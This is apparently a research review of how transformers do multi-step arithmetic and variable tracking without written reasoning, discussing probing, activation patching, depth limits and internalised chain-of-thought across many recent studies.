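| Mistral 7B, internalised | 5 | 4.8 | 1.8 | 5.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, prompted | 3 | 99.8 | 89.0 | 90.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, prompted | 4 | 83.2 | 41.9 | 80.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, prompted | 5 | 65.2 | 14.9 | 59.1 |

The internalised model did much worse on reversed problems, although Yu had expected it to do better because it seemed to work in steps. When he probed it on these problems, he could decode the starting value but not the intermediate results or the answer. Mistral hadn't learned a general way of solving for A, whatever it does with equations in the usual order.

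The model's training may be part of the reason. Deng and colleagues had trained it to internalise its reasoning on GSM8K, so even the original equations differed from the word problems it had trained on. The number of layers can't be the only constraint, because the model did better on scaled problems with four steps than on those with three.

The effect of reversing the equations also makes it less certain where the model computes the results. The last token can use every equation in either order, so the order should matter less if all the computation happened there. The model can solve each equation as soon as it reads it in the usual order, and may already have stored some results at the end of their equations, whereas in reverse order it can't solve any until it reads the last one. Alternatively, all the computation may happen at the last token, but the model may have learned to retrieve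 the equations only in their usual order.

Qwen's results are also hard to reconcile with the simplest account of its method, which is that it adds up the changes. Addition gives the same total in any order, yet reversing the problems cut Qwen's five-step accuracy from 65.2% to 14.9%. Yu published probe results for reversed problems only for Mistral, so his experiment doesn't show how Qwen solved 89.0% of the reversed three-step problems.

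The two models differ in much more than their training, so a cleaner experiment would probe one model before and after internalisation. Yu chose a 72B model because ordinary models of around 7B could hardly solve multi-step problems without writing out the steps, but even a model that failed these problems would have been a useful baseline for the probes.

### Would other positions have shown more?

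In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024) probed every layer at every token, using equations much like Yu's but with results from 0 to 9. They also made sure that no sum, such as 1 + 2, appeared in both the training and test sets.

While Qwen2.5-7B was reading the question, the best probe at any position decoded results that needed one sum with 36% to 51% accuracy, and results that needed two or three sums with only 17% to 23%. Once the model began writing out its solution, accuracy rose to between 95% and 100% for every value it needed. In patching experiments, replacing hidden states in the written steps often changed the answer, while replacing those in the question had little effect.

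Even a search of every position found little beyond the first sum. But these models were about to write out their reasoning, following three worked examples in the prompt, so they didn't need to calculate later steps in advance. They might have calculated different things while reading if they had been asked to answer immediately.

*All for One* (2025) studies models that do answer at once, on a range of mental arithmetic problems. The researchers suppressed input-specific computation in the early layers, let information pass between tokens in only a few middle layers, and forced all remaining computation to happen at the last token. Accuracy stayed high, so the last token can do the meaningful computation in ordinary models, which makes Yu's choice of position more reasonable for Qwen. This doesn't show that an undisturbed model does all its computation there, or that an internalised model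 does.

### How many steps fit into a fixed number of layers?

Yu concluded that the number of layers severely limits what a model can do without written reasoning. Researchers have proved such a limit for some tasks. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) treats a forward pass as a circuit of fixed depth. A longer question makes the circuit wider but no deeper. The paper defines a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any such circuit can reach on it.

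The main test case is to apply a series of rearrangements to five objects and report the overall result. Each rearrangement is one of the 60 even ones (the group A₅), and the order in which they are applied matters. As the series gets longer, the ceiling on accuracy for models that answer directly falls to 1 in 60, the rate for guessing. Small transformers that wrote out each running result solved series of every length tested, from 8 to 128. Those that answered directly did well on short series, but their accuracy collapsed at a length that grew with the number of layers.

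On a task like this, no training method can make a model answer long questions without a trace. Adding a fixed number of continuous thoughts doesn't help, because a constant number of forward passes still has a fixed depth.

But this limit doesn't explain why Mistral failed at five steps. The theorems describe what happens as inputs grow without bound, so they don't settle whether 32 layers are enough for five lines. Sums are also easier than rearrangements, because a network can in principle add many numbers at once. The 12-layer GPT-2 that Lin and colleagues trained from scratch solved five-step chains perfectly. Mistral probably ran out of layers because it had learned a method that took the steps one at a time and started late.

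A network can also get through a chain faster than one step per layer. *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules* (2025) puts the maximum number of steps in one forward pass at between 2^(L−1) − 1 and (3^(L−1) − 1)/2 for a transformer with L layers and large enough hidden vectors. For three layers that means three or four steps, and a trained three-layer network reached the predicted maximum. For 32 layers the lower figure is over two billion, which is too large to be a practical estimate.

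The number grows so fast because the network can combine several pairs of steps at the same time. In the five-equation problem, the idea would work like this:

1. Combine A = B − 1 with B = C + 5 to get A = C + 4. In the same layer, combine C = D + 2 with D = E − 5 to get C = E − 3.
2. Combine the two results to get A = E + 1.
3. Put in E = 8 to get 9.

A network that worked this way would be reasoning soundly, but a probe might not find the running totals 3, 5 and 10. The failure to find them in Qwen is therefore weak evidence that it was guessing.

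Ordinary models don't seem to make much use of extra depth, however. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) tested the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 families on questions that require several linked facts or results. They found no evidence that the models used more layers to combine partial results when a question had more links. When they fitted linear maps from a shallow model's layers to a deeper model's, layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the deeper model spreads the same computation over more layers. If the earlier Qwen2.5 family behaves similarly, an 80-layer Qwen2.5 model may not have room for many more steps than a 32-layer model.

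### Moving states from written reasoning into a direct answer

Two patching studies examine whether a hidden state from a written solution can help the same model when it is prompted for only the answer. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on GSM8K in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*. They ran each question twice, once asking for step-by-step reasoning and once asking for only the final number. Then they copied the hidden state of a single token from the written solution into the last position of the answer-only prompt, at the same layer, and let the model continue.

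For Llama, at least one patch produced the right answer on 99.5% of questions, compared with 8.7% for the direct prompt alone. But the researchers tried every written token at about half of the layers, usually thousands of attempts per question. When they replaced the states behind successful patches with random vectors of the same length, 20.7% still led to the right answer. With so many attempts, some successes don't depend on the written solution.

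The model's behavior after a patch is more informative. It was right 62.5% of the time when it went on to write a full solution, but only 10.8% of the time when it gave just an answer, which is hardly better than with no patch. States from the first quarter of the written solution worked best, although the model had done little of the arithmetic by then. States from verbs also worked much better than states from the results of calculations (41.8% against 19.2%). If the patches had helped mainly by supplying intermediate results, one would expect the reverse. Most of the benefit seems to come from getting the model to start reasoning in writing again.

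A follow-up, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, extended the method to 25 tasks and 9,120 questions with the same two models. It labels each written token's state by whether patching it in leads to the right answer, which happened for 17% of states in Llama and 28% in Qwen. Given one successful and one unsuccessful state from the same task, a linear probe ranked the successful one higher about 84% of the time for Llama and 80% for Qwen. A probe trained on one task also beat chance on another in 587 of 600 pairings. However, these probes predict whether a patch will work, not the value of any step. They also use states from the written solution, so they don't test Yu's finding that the middle values are missing when a model answers directly.

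The researchers then averaged each question's successful states, subtracted half the average of its unsuccessful ones, and turned the last hidden state of the direct prompt to point in the resulting direction. They made this change once, before the model generated anything. Mean accuracy rose from 46% to 85% for Llama and from 52% to 86% for Qwen, above the 69% and 77% they reached with full written reasoning. The models generated an average of 19 tokens per question, compared with 197 and 245 with full written reasoning.

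Finding these directions requires the correct answers, because the labels depend on them. For a yes-or-no question, picking the states that lead to the right answer is probably close to picking the answer itself. On true-or-false logic expressions, both models scored 100% with two or three tokens. When the researchers trained a regression to predict the direction from the direct prompt alone, accuracy was the same as without intervention. Averaging the directions over a whole task didn't raise mean accuracy either.

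On arithmetic, the models didn't answer directly even after the intervention. Llama's GSM8K accuracy rose from 9% to 86%, but it wrote 39 tokens per question, with steps back in the text as short calculations such as $21 + $50 = $71. GSM8K and a set of multi-step arithmetic expressions were also the only tasks on which the task-wide average direction gained more than ten points for both models. Because intermediate results differ between questions, an average direction can't supply them, though it can push the models to write out the calculation.

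## What happens when the equations are given in a different order?

Yu's internalised Mistral did much worse on reversed equations, but it had trained on word problems, so his test couldn't show whether training had made it dependent on one order. Lin and colleagues trained one GPT-2 on equations that always came in the order of calculation and another on shuffled equations, and the two networks learned different methods.

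Neither network ever saw a reasoning trace, so the experiment shows what direct-answer training can produce, not what removing traces does.

### A network that works through the equations in order

A typical problem asks for the value of c:

```
a = 6 + 2
b = a - 3
c = 4 + b
```

Each equation after the first combines the previous variable with a single number. All results are modulo 23, so every number fits in one token. Lin and colleagues generated 25,000 templates for each length from two to five steps and filled in each template with two different sets of letters. With only one set, the network failed on familiar templates with new letters. Plus and minus were equally likely, and the variable was equally likely to come before or after the number, so one in four of the later equations subtracts a variable, as in b = 3 − a.

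The network could have memorised partial results, so the researchers dropped test problems that began with the same calculations as a training problem. If a training problem began with f = 1 + 2 followed by s = 3 − f, no test problem could begin with those two calculations, even with different letters.

When the equations were always in order, the 12-layer network could still solve problems longer than the five steps in its training data. Its accuracy fell only from 100% to 99% on six-step problems and to nearly 90% on seven-step ones.

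To find out how, Lin and colleagues took activations from a run on an altered question and patched them into a run on the original. They measured the proportional drop in the logit of the correct answer, r:

effect = (logit_clean(r) − logit_patched(r)) / logit_clean(r)

The researchers replaced activations in blocks of two layers by two tokens because replacing one activation at a time had very little effect. They suspect that the network combines several routes to the answer.

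When only the first number in the question was changed, the patches with large effects were mostly at the ends of the equations and formed a diagonal, with each equation's effect higher in the network than the previous one's. Changing the first operator gave a similar pattern. The information moving along the diagonal could be the first number itself or a total that includes it.

A further experiment changed the inputs to a step while holding its result fixed. Suppose the original question is a = 4 + 6, d = a + 5, c = 1 + d, which makes d 15. Two altered versions start with a = 4 + 1:

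| Version | a | Second equation | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | d = a + 5 | 15 |
| Result unchanged | 5 | d = a + 10 | 15 |
| Result changed | 5 | d = a + 4 | 9 |

If the network computes d and then uses only d, patches from the version where d is unchanged should stop having an effect once d is available. Lin and colleagues found that the effect of these patches faded between the second and third equations, while patches from the version where d changed still had a strong effect there.

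This comparison doesn't quite prove that the network has added the numbers up. An activation that held 4, 1 and 10 as separate terms would also leave the answer unchanged, because they still sum to 15. However, the network's accuracy on seven-step problems varied only slightly with the number of subtracted variables. A running total is the simpler explanation, because the network could subtract it with one operation, whereas it would have to reverse the sign of each term in a list.

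The researchers also limited how far back each token could attend. Every equation is six tokens long, so with a window of six, the last token of an equation can attend only to that equation. With this window, the network completely lost its ability to solve five-step problems. Accuracy recovered quickly once the window was long enough to include the end of the previous equation. The network therefore doesn't have to go back to the original numbers at every step, because the end of each equation holds the information needed for the next one. Patching the components separately suggested that attention in the middle layers passes these results along. The feed-forward steps mattered most in the early and final layers.

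### Shuffled equations

Lin and colleagues then trained a network on the same kind of problem with the equations shuffled, using up to five different orders per template. Its accuracy (in %) fell steadily with length, and the order of the equations at test time made little difference:

| Order at test | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 100 | 87 | 57 | 43 | 23 |
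| Reverse | 100 | 81 | 51 | 38 | 19 |
| Random | 100 | 83 | 53 | 37 | 23 |

Subtracted variables made far more difference. On five-step problems in forward order, the network got 92% right when no equation subtracted a variable, 20% when one did, and 4% when two did. Guessing among 23 possible answers would also give about 4%.

Most of the overall score comes from problems with no subtracted variable. Under the rules that generated the data, about 32% of five-step problems have no subtracted variable and another 42% have one. Accuracies of 92% on the first group and 20% on the second would give an overall accuracy of about 38%, close to the measured 43%. The figure of roughly 40% therefore mainly reflects how many test problems have no subtracted variable.

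### Why b = a − 3 is easy and b = 3 − a is not

Apart from the first equation, each equation has the form

vₖ = sₖ·vₖ₋₁ + nₖ

where nₖ is the number in the equation together with its sign, and sₖ is −1 if the equation subtracts the variable and +1 otherwise. Three equations combine into

v₃ = n₃ + s₃·n₂ + s₃·s₂·v₁

If no equation subtracts a variable, every s is +1 and the answer is the sum of the signed numbers. In the problem above, that sum is 6 + 2 − 3 + 4 = 9. The order doesn't matter, since 4 − 3 + 6 + 2 is also 9. The network doesn't have to keep track of which variable is which, because these problems contain no irrelevant equations.

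Replacing b = a − 3 with b = 3 − a changes the correct value of b to 3 − 8 = −5, or 18 modulo 23, and the correct value of c to 22. Adding the numbers with the signs in front of them gives 6 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 15 for c, and treating the equation as if it were still b = a − 3 gives 9. To get the right answer in one sum, the network would have to calculate −6 − 2 + 3 + 4 = −1, which is 22 modulo 23.

The minus sign in the equation for b therefore reverses the signs of the 6 and the 2, which are in a different equation. The network can't account for this unless it has worked out that a stands for 6 + 2. If the last equation also subtracted, as in c = 4 − b, the 3 would change sign once, and the 6 and 2 would change sign twice and end up positive again. A network could still add all the numbers at once by counting how many subtracted variables follow each one in the chain, but it would first have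 to reconstruct the chain from the shuffled equations.

Lin and colleagues looked for this difference inside a network started from a pretrained GPT-2 Medium, because the ones trained from scratch were too inaccurate. On three-step problems, if the equation had the form a + 3, 3 + a or a − 3, only patches at the numbers and the output position affected the answer. With 3 − a, patches at the variable's token also affected it. This fits the idea that the network normally skips the variables and adds up the numbers. It also suggests that the pretrained network looked up a variable's value when it had to subtract that value.

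### Is the fixed-order network using a shortcut?

In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, Lin and colleagues argue that both networks use shortcuts. The one trained on shuffled equations skips the intermediate results. The one trained on ordered equations computes them, but it can do so without tracking variables because each step uses the value from the equation just before. They count this as a shortcut too because, in their view, true reasoning means finding the right variable first and then calculating.

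That is a broad use of the word, since the fixed-order network does compute the steps the problem requires. Its method handles subtracted variables and extends to chains longer than any in its training. The method is still narrow, since the network would presumably fail if the equations came in a different order or if an unrelated equation came between them. "Implicit reasoning depends heavily on the training data" would summarize the two results better than the title does.

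The failure on shuffled equations still needs an explanation, because adding up the signed numbers didn't work on the training data either. About 68% of randomly generated five-step problems subtract at least one variable, so training repeatedly penalised the network for its errors, but it didn't learn a better method.

### Depth, data or training?

Twelve layers are enough for seven steps in a fixed order, so the steps alone don't use up the layers, but looking up variables could take extra ones. In *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning*, Altabaa, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that their network used one layer to retrieve the names of the variables it needed and another to fetch their values. At two layers per step, a five-step problem would take 10 of the 12 layers.

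The order of the equations can affect whether a very shallow network solves the problem. In *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules*, a three-layer network trained on four-step chains reached only 35% to 40% accuracy. The paper's theory predicts that a network of this depth can solve four-step chains only when the links appear in certain orders. When the researchers moved one link of a chain, the network's attention patterns became disorganised.

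Yet when Lin and colleagues trained a 24-layer version from scratch on shuffled equations, it did no better than the 12-layer one. Pretrained weights and more data helped a great deal. These are the accuracies (in %) on five-step problems in random order, by the number of subtracted variables:

| Network and training data | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 12 layers, from scratch | 90 | 9 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
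| GPT-2 Medium, 24 layers, pretrained | 100 | 90 | 83 | 35 | 8 |
| The same, with 50,000 templates per length | 100 | 97 | 92 | 70 | 26 |
| The same, with 500,000 five-step templates | 100 | 100 | 95 | 81 | 44 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, pretrained | 100 | 89 | 81 | 74 | 61 |

Lin and colleagues conclude that more data doesn't fix the underlying flaw, because the networks still fail when nearly all the variables are subtracted. Their results support a weaker conclusion. A network that solves 95% of shuffled problems with two subtracted variables can't just be adding up the numbers as they appear. The remaining failures are concentrated in the rarest problems. All four variables are subtracted in only 1 in 256 five-step problems, or about 100 of the original 25,000 templates and about 2,000 of the 500,000.

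When the researchers included every possible order of every template in the training data, the network quickly overfitted, and its loss on new problems hardly fell. Larger pretrained GPT-2 models did no better than GPT-2 Medium. Pretraining on text may help because it teaches the network to find earlier mentions of a name, but the experiments don't test this.

Learning to track variables from final answers alone seems to be hard, especially for a network that starts from random weights. Depth doesn't seem to be the main problem. It is still unclear how the improved networks get their answers. They might compute each variable in turn, or count sign changes and add everything at once.

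### Networks that learned to track variables

Later experiments with other tasks show that small networks can learn to track variables, although none of them uses Lin and colleagues' shuffled arithmetic.

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a 12-layer network on 17-line programs made of lines like k = 2, j = k and w = j. The last line asks for the value of one variable, which can be up to four lookups away. The programs also contain irrelevant chains, so the network can't just combine everything it reads. But the task requires no arithmetic, only copying a number, and every variable has a value before another line refers to it.

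The network learned from final answers alone and eventually got more than 99.9% of new programs right, but for a long time it relied on a crude heuristic. Its accuracy jumped from 12% to 56% when it learned to pick numbers from the first two lines, which often contain the answer to long chains. Accuracy stayed near 56% until at least training step 14,000, then climbed above 99% between steps 34,000 and 105,400.

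Wu and colleagues then patched in activations from a program with a different starting number. In most programs, the new number moved along the right-hand sides of the equations in the relevant chain, and attention heads in layers 6 to 9 did most of the lookups. The general method had been added on top of the old heuristic, which the network still often used when the answer was on the first line, sending the number directly to the output position.

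A researcher who had stopped at step 14,000 might have concluded that this network could only use shortcuts. Lin and colleagues may also have stopped training their shuffled network too early, but longer training alone may not be enough, because their networks overfitted easily.

Altabaa and colleagues used arithmetic modulo 23, like Lin and colleagues, but added multiplication and let values feed into several later equations. A problem counted as solved only if the network got every value right. Networks trained only to output the final values failed on all but small problems, even at sizes they had seen in training. Networks that wrote reasoning traces solved nearly all problems with up to 32 values, the largest in their training data, but became unreliable soon after about 40.

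Their most successful design runs the same block of layers repeatedly, with more repetitions for deeper problems. During training, it gets a target for each intermediate value as soon as that value should be available:

loss = Σₜ Σᵢ 1[depth(xᵢ) ≤ t] · ℓ(W·hᵢ(t), value(xᵢ))

Here hᵢ(t) is the hidden vector for variable xᵢ after t repetitions, W is a linear readout, and ℓ is the prediction error. The bracket equals 1 once t reaches the variable's depth (the number of rounds needed to reach it), and 0 before that. The design also converts the hidden vectors to discrete symbols between repetitions and trains the network to correct deliberate errors. With all these features, the network solved nearly every problem with up to 128 values.

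This network's intermediate results are readable because training forces them to be, so finding them doesn't help show whether an internalised model would keep such results on its own. The experiment also doesn't directly test shuffling the equations. In the example problem, every value appears before the equations that need it.

*The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (Vompa and Tammet, 2026) is more relevant to the question of traces. Vompa and Tammet train networks to determine whether a statement follows from facts and rules such as "if p and q, then r". In the most effective setup, each training example contains both a direct answer and a reasoning trace, and a mask prevents either from attending to the other. The traces are never removed from the training data, so these aren't internalised models, but the same network learns to solve each problem with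 and without writing out a trace.

Adding the traces raised direct-answer accuracy an average of 18.9 percentage points on problems from a generator that the network hadn't trained on. Letting all the tokens in the question attend to one another added 8.4 points. An ordinary language model can't apply a rule immediately if the relevant facts come later, and reversed equations pose the same problem.

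Vompa and Tammet also tried to block shortcuts by adding pairs of nearly identical problems with opposite answers. This improved direct answers by 7.1 points when the training also included traces, but made no clear difference when it didn't. Vompa and Tammet suggest that a network that has relied on misleading cues may have nothing to learn from once those cues are gone. That could also explain why penalising the sum of signed numbers didn't lead Lin and colleagues' network to track variables.

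With the traces, the paired problems and full attention across the question, direct answers caught up with written reasoning as Vompa and Tammet increased the number of layers from 8 to 128, but only on problems that needed up to six rounds of inference, the maximum in training. Written reasoning still worked better on problems that needed more rounds. Linear probes were also better at identifying provable intermediate statements in the deeper networks, though the researchers didn't test whether the networks used this information.

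### Large models prompted to answer directly

Lin and colleagues also gave three-step problems to four ordinary large models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama-3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B) and prompted them to give only the answer. Every result was between 0 and 22, so the models didn't have to work modulo 23. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from nearly 100% with no subtracted variables to about 30% with two. It did better on nine-step problems with no subtracted variables than on three-step problems with two.

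When the researchers rewrote the equations as sentences about numbers of apples, accuracy again fell as the number of subtracted variables rose. In forward order, GPT-4o scored 94%, 47% and 28% with zero, one and two subtracted variables, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 98%, 79% and 35%. Changing the order usually affected accuracy less, although Claude's score with two subtracted variables fell from 35% to 5% in reverse order.

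Lin and colleagues infer from these scores that the large models were also adding signed numbers, but they didn't examine the models' activations. Scores of around 30% are well above guessing, so the models must have solved some of the hard problems in another way. The results are also two years old and can't be extended to current systems.

In more recent tests, the difficulty of answering directly depended heavily on the operation. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports that models with little or no written reasoning were excellent at addition but poor at multiplication and division, even in a single calculation. Models that did well on the harder operations wrote between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens per calculation. A model that fails on a chain that includes multiplication may therefore be failing at the arithmetic rather than at linking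 the steps.

He and colleagues gave competition maths problems to open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and erased each model's finished reasoning trace before it answered. Accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the trace's tokens did as much damage as erasing it, but shuffling its sentences did no harm, presumably because the answer was still readable. These models had learned to rely on their traces, so they may lose less accuracy if trained to answer directly.

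Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, tested whether a pretrained model that answers directly passes on an intermediate result, as Lin and colleagues' fixed-order network does. The problems had two steps, b = d₁ ± d₂ and a = k ± b, with single-digit values. In problems that the model had answered correctly, Merin replaced its hidden states at all five positions between the equation for b and the token before the answer. The replacements came from a problem with a different value of b.

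If those positions had carried b, the answer should have changed to match the new value. It did so in only 0.2% to 0.3% of cases, compared with 88% to 90% when Merin replaced the state at one of the input numbers. Yet a standard probe could read b with up to 58% accuracy at the last token of the prompt. The patch did not change the equation for b, so the model could still have computed b there and used it directly when answering. It could also have combined the digits only at the end.

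Pretrained models do use unwritten intermediate results in some other tasks. When Merin asked Qwen2.5-7B for the capital of the country in which a given city lies, the model never wrote the country's name. Swapping the part of the hidden state that encoded the country changed the answer to the new country's capital 79 percentage points more often than a random swap did. The country was even easier to decode at the last token of the prompt, with 92% to 100% accuracy from layer 12 onwards, but replacing the entire state there had no effect on the answer.

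Memorised connections between cities and capitals could make such questions easier. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) rules this out by training Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts. The models couldn't combine two invented facts without writing out the connection, but they could combine an invented fact with a real one. They had never seen the invented and real facts together, so they must have linked them internally for at least some of their direct answers.

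## Does a model taught multiplication keep the steps it was shown?

A model taught multiplication probably doesn't keep the steps in the form it was shown. The clearest evidence comes from Bai and colleagues, who trained a small network to multiply four-digit numbers and removed the reasoning traces in stages during training. The network seems to gather the information it needs for each digit of the answer, but it groups the calculation differently from the traces it learned from. The researchers didn't look for the written steps, so this conclusion is partly an inference.

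### Two ways to work out 12 × 34

The traces multiply the first number by each digit of the second in turn. For 12 × 34, they give 12 × 4 = 48, then 12 × 30 = 360, then the running sum, 408. Four-digit problems have four of these partial products, with a running sum after the second and third. The trace for 8331 × 5015, for example, starts with 41,655, 83,310 and their sum, 124,965.

One can also work out the answer a digit at a time, starting from the right. Number the digits of each number from the right, so that a₀ is the ones digit of the first number and b₀ is the ones digit of the second. For each column k:

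s_k = Σ a_i·b_j, over all pairs with i + j = k

ĉ_k = s_k + r_{k−1}

c_k = ĉ_k mod 10, and r_k = ⌊ĉ_k / 10⌋

Here s_k is the column sum and r_k is the carry passed to the next column, with nothing carried into the first. Adding the incoming carry to the column sum gives the combined value, ĉ_k. Its last digit is the answer digit c_k, and the rest becomes the next carry. The two methods fit into one table:

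| | Hundreds | Tens | Ones | Written in the trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 × 4 | | 4 | 8 | 48 |
| 12 × 30 | 3 | 6 | | 360 |
| Column sum | 3 | 10 | 8 | |
| Incoming carry | 1 | 0 | 0 | |
| Combined value | 4 | 10 | 8 | |
| Answer digit | 4 | 0 | 8 | 408 |

Both methods use the same four products of single digits: 8, 4, 6 and 3. The trace adds them along the rows, while the other method adds them down the columns. A network could therefore hold 8, 10 and 4 and get every digit right without computing 48 or 360. The column values don't determine the partial products in the trace. For 34 × 12 they are again 8, 10 and 4, but the partial products are 68 and 340.

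Bai and colleagues probed for the combined values. They report no probe for the partial products, so the network could hold those as well.

### The same network with and without traces

The researchers looked for the simplest task on which staged removal works and training on answers alone doesn't. They found it in four-digit multiplication, where the smallest network that succeeded had two layers with four attention heads each. They trained it from scratch on 80,800 problems, writing all numbers in reverse so that the ones digit came first. After 13 epochs, it answered all 1,000 test problems correctly.

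An identical network trained only on answers got about 1% of the problems right, though it got about 81% of the individual digits right. Neither training for 60 epochs nor using 12 layers and eight heads made a difference. The network quickly learned the two rightmost digits and the leftmost one, and eventually the hundreds digit, but it never learned the four digits in between.

The outer digits are easier because they depend on less of the input. The ones digit depends on a single product, and the leading digit depends mostly on the leading digits of the two inputs. The thousands digit depends on ten products. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) reports a related pattern in transformers trained to multiply 40- and 50-digit numbers by a single digit. They learned the digits of the answer from both ends at once. A learner following the school method would start at the right and work left,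 so the networks learn digits in a different order from the written procedure.

### What each answer digit depends on

To see which inputs the networks used, Bai and colleagues replaced one input digit at random and measured how much the logit of each answer digit changed. They used 1,000 problems for each combination of input and answer digit. In the internalised network, the answer digits responded to the correct inputs, including those several places further right that affect them only through carries. In the answer-only network, the middle answer digits did not respond to some of these inputs.

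This intervention changes the question rather than the activations. It shows that the internalised network's answers depend on the right digits, but it can't distinguish the two methods in the table, because both use the same digits.

The researchers trained the probe, a linear regression, to predict the combined value at the position where the network was about to write each answer digit. They read the vector between the second layer's attention and feed-forward steps, for the five columns from the hundreds to the millions. The mean absolute error was much lower for the internalised network than for the answer-only one. This is a difference in the size of the errors, although *Why Can't Powerful LLMs Learn Multiplication?*, the University of Chicago's account for general readers, describes the values as decodable in only one of the networks.

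Since a linear probe can do the adding itself, the result doesn't show that the network had added the products, or even computed them. The probe may have done better on the internalised network only because that network had moved more of the relevant digits to the right position. A regression on the input digits, or on an untrained network's activations, would have helped to settle this, but Bai and colleagues report neither. In the millions column, the combined value is also the first two digits of the answer, so a successful probe there could be detecting the answer itself.

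### Pairs of digits stored at earlier positions

The best evidence that the network regrouped the calculation comes from its attention patterns, averaged over 1,000 test problems. At each position after the first few, every first-layer head attends to just two digits, one from each number. The second layer then attends to the positions where the first layer gathered the digit pairs it needs.

The hundreds digit, for example, needs a₂b₀, a₁b₁ and a₀b₂, plus the carry from the tens column. The network gathers the pairs like this:

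1. At the position of b₀, two first-layer heads attend to a₂ and b₀.
2. At the position of b₂, one head attends to a₁ and b₁, and another to a₀ and b₂.
3. At the position of the ones digit of the answer, the heads attend to a₁ and b₀, and to a₀ and b₁. The network needs these pairs to work out the carry.
4. When the network is about to write the hundreds digit, two second-layer heads attend to these positions and retrieve what they hold.

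The three main pairs belong to the same column, but each comes from a different line of the trace. A network following the trace would first have multiplied every digit of the first number by b₀.

Bai and colleagues describe the first layer as storing the products of these pairs. That goes a step beyond what the attention patterns show. If a head gives a share α of its attention to one digit and the rest to the other, its output is roughly

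α·A_i + (1 − α)·B_j

where A_i and B_j are vectors for the two digits. The researchers confirmed this geometry in plots of the head outputs, which show ten clusters with a smaller copy of the same arrangement inside each. But the output is a sum of two vectors, and it tells later layers which digits are involved without giving their product. The first layer's feed-forward step could compute the product from it. The probe results would fit that, since the researchers took their readings before the second feed-forward step, but they didn't test for individual products.

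The network might also not need to compute an exact carry. It writes the answer from right to left, so it can use the digits it has already written to correct an estimate. In 12 × 34, if it estimates the total in the tens column at about 9 and has just written a 0, the total must be 10 and the carry into the hundreds column must be 1. Bai and colleagues didn't test for this, but it would be consistent with their difficulty in finding where the network gets a₀b₀ when it computes the hundreds digit, since a₀b₀ affects that digit only through carries.

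The paper also reports no activation patching, so its account of storage and retrieval relies on attention patterns. Patching the vector at b₂ and checking the hundreds digit would test that account directly. To look for the written steps, a researcher could use pairs like 12 × 34 and 34 × 12, which have the same combined values but different partial products.

### Digits on two pentagons

The internalised network represents digits with repeating waves, called a Fourier encoding. For a digit n, six functions account for most of the pattern: a constant, cos(2πn/10), sin(2πn/10), cos(2πn/5), sin(2πn/5) and (−1)ⁿ, which separates even digits from odd ones. This suits arithmetic that keeps only the last digit, because the waves repeat every ten steps, so 10 has the same encoding as 0. In a plot of the final hidden vectors at the hundreds digit, the even digits form one pentagon and the odd digits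 form a parallel one.

The six functions explain a median of 84% of the variance in the network's digit embeddings and 99% in its final hidden vectors. Six functions fitted to ten random values would explain about 56% on average, so the 84% is less impressive than it sounds. The researchers also report a perfect fit after adding the remaining frequencies, but the resulting ten functions can fit any ten values.

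The answer-only network showed no obvious pattern at the hundreds digit but eventually learned that digit, so the pentagons are apparently not necessary for getting a digit right. They also reflect how the network represents digits, so they provide little evidence about which intermediate results it computes.

### Training on column values instead of traces

If traces help because they push the network towards useful intermediate values, then training it on such values directly should also work. Bai and colleagues tested this with a second network of the same size. They gave it no traces, but attached a linear regression to two of the attention heads in the second layer and trained it to predict the combined value at each answer digit. The total loss was

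L = L_LM + λ · (1/2) Σ_h (1/8) Σ_k (z_k^h − ĉ_k)²

L_LM is the usual loss for predicting the next token, z_k^h is the prediction from head h for column k, and λ is the weight of the extra term. The regression error flows back into the network, so it changes what the network learns, whereas an ordinary probe only reads the network's hidden states.

This network reached 99% accuracy. Like the answer-only network, it learned the outer digits first, but it then learned the middle ones too. Two layers are therefore enough for four-digit multiplication, and the answer-only network failed because training didn't lead it to a solution. The successful networks had the same architecture and differed only in their training, yet the University of Chicago's account attributes the failure partly to the lack of an architecture for storing and retrieving intermediate information.

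The experiment removes the traces but still supervises intermediate steps. For each problem, the network gets eight numbers worked out by a method that people already know. Bai and colleagues call the target a "running sum", which is a little confusing because in the traces that term means a total of partial products, such as 408, while here it means a combined value, such as 10.

Both kinds of supervision work, which suggests that the network doesn't need to be taught one particular set of steps. Intermediate targets that are easier to learn than the middle digits of the answer may be enough. But the researchers didn't try training the regression on the written partial products, or on numbers that aren't useful for multiplication, so it isn't clear how much the choice of target matters.

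The second network also shows that networks can hold similar information without using the same mechanism. Like the internalised network, it stores pairs of digits at earlier positions, but it also has a head that attends at once to all the digits needed for an answer digit. It was trained to make the combined values decodable, so finding them there is no evidence about whether the internalised network computes them.

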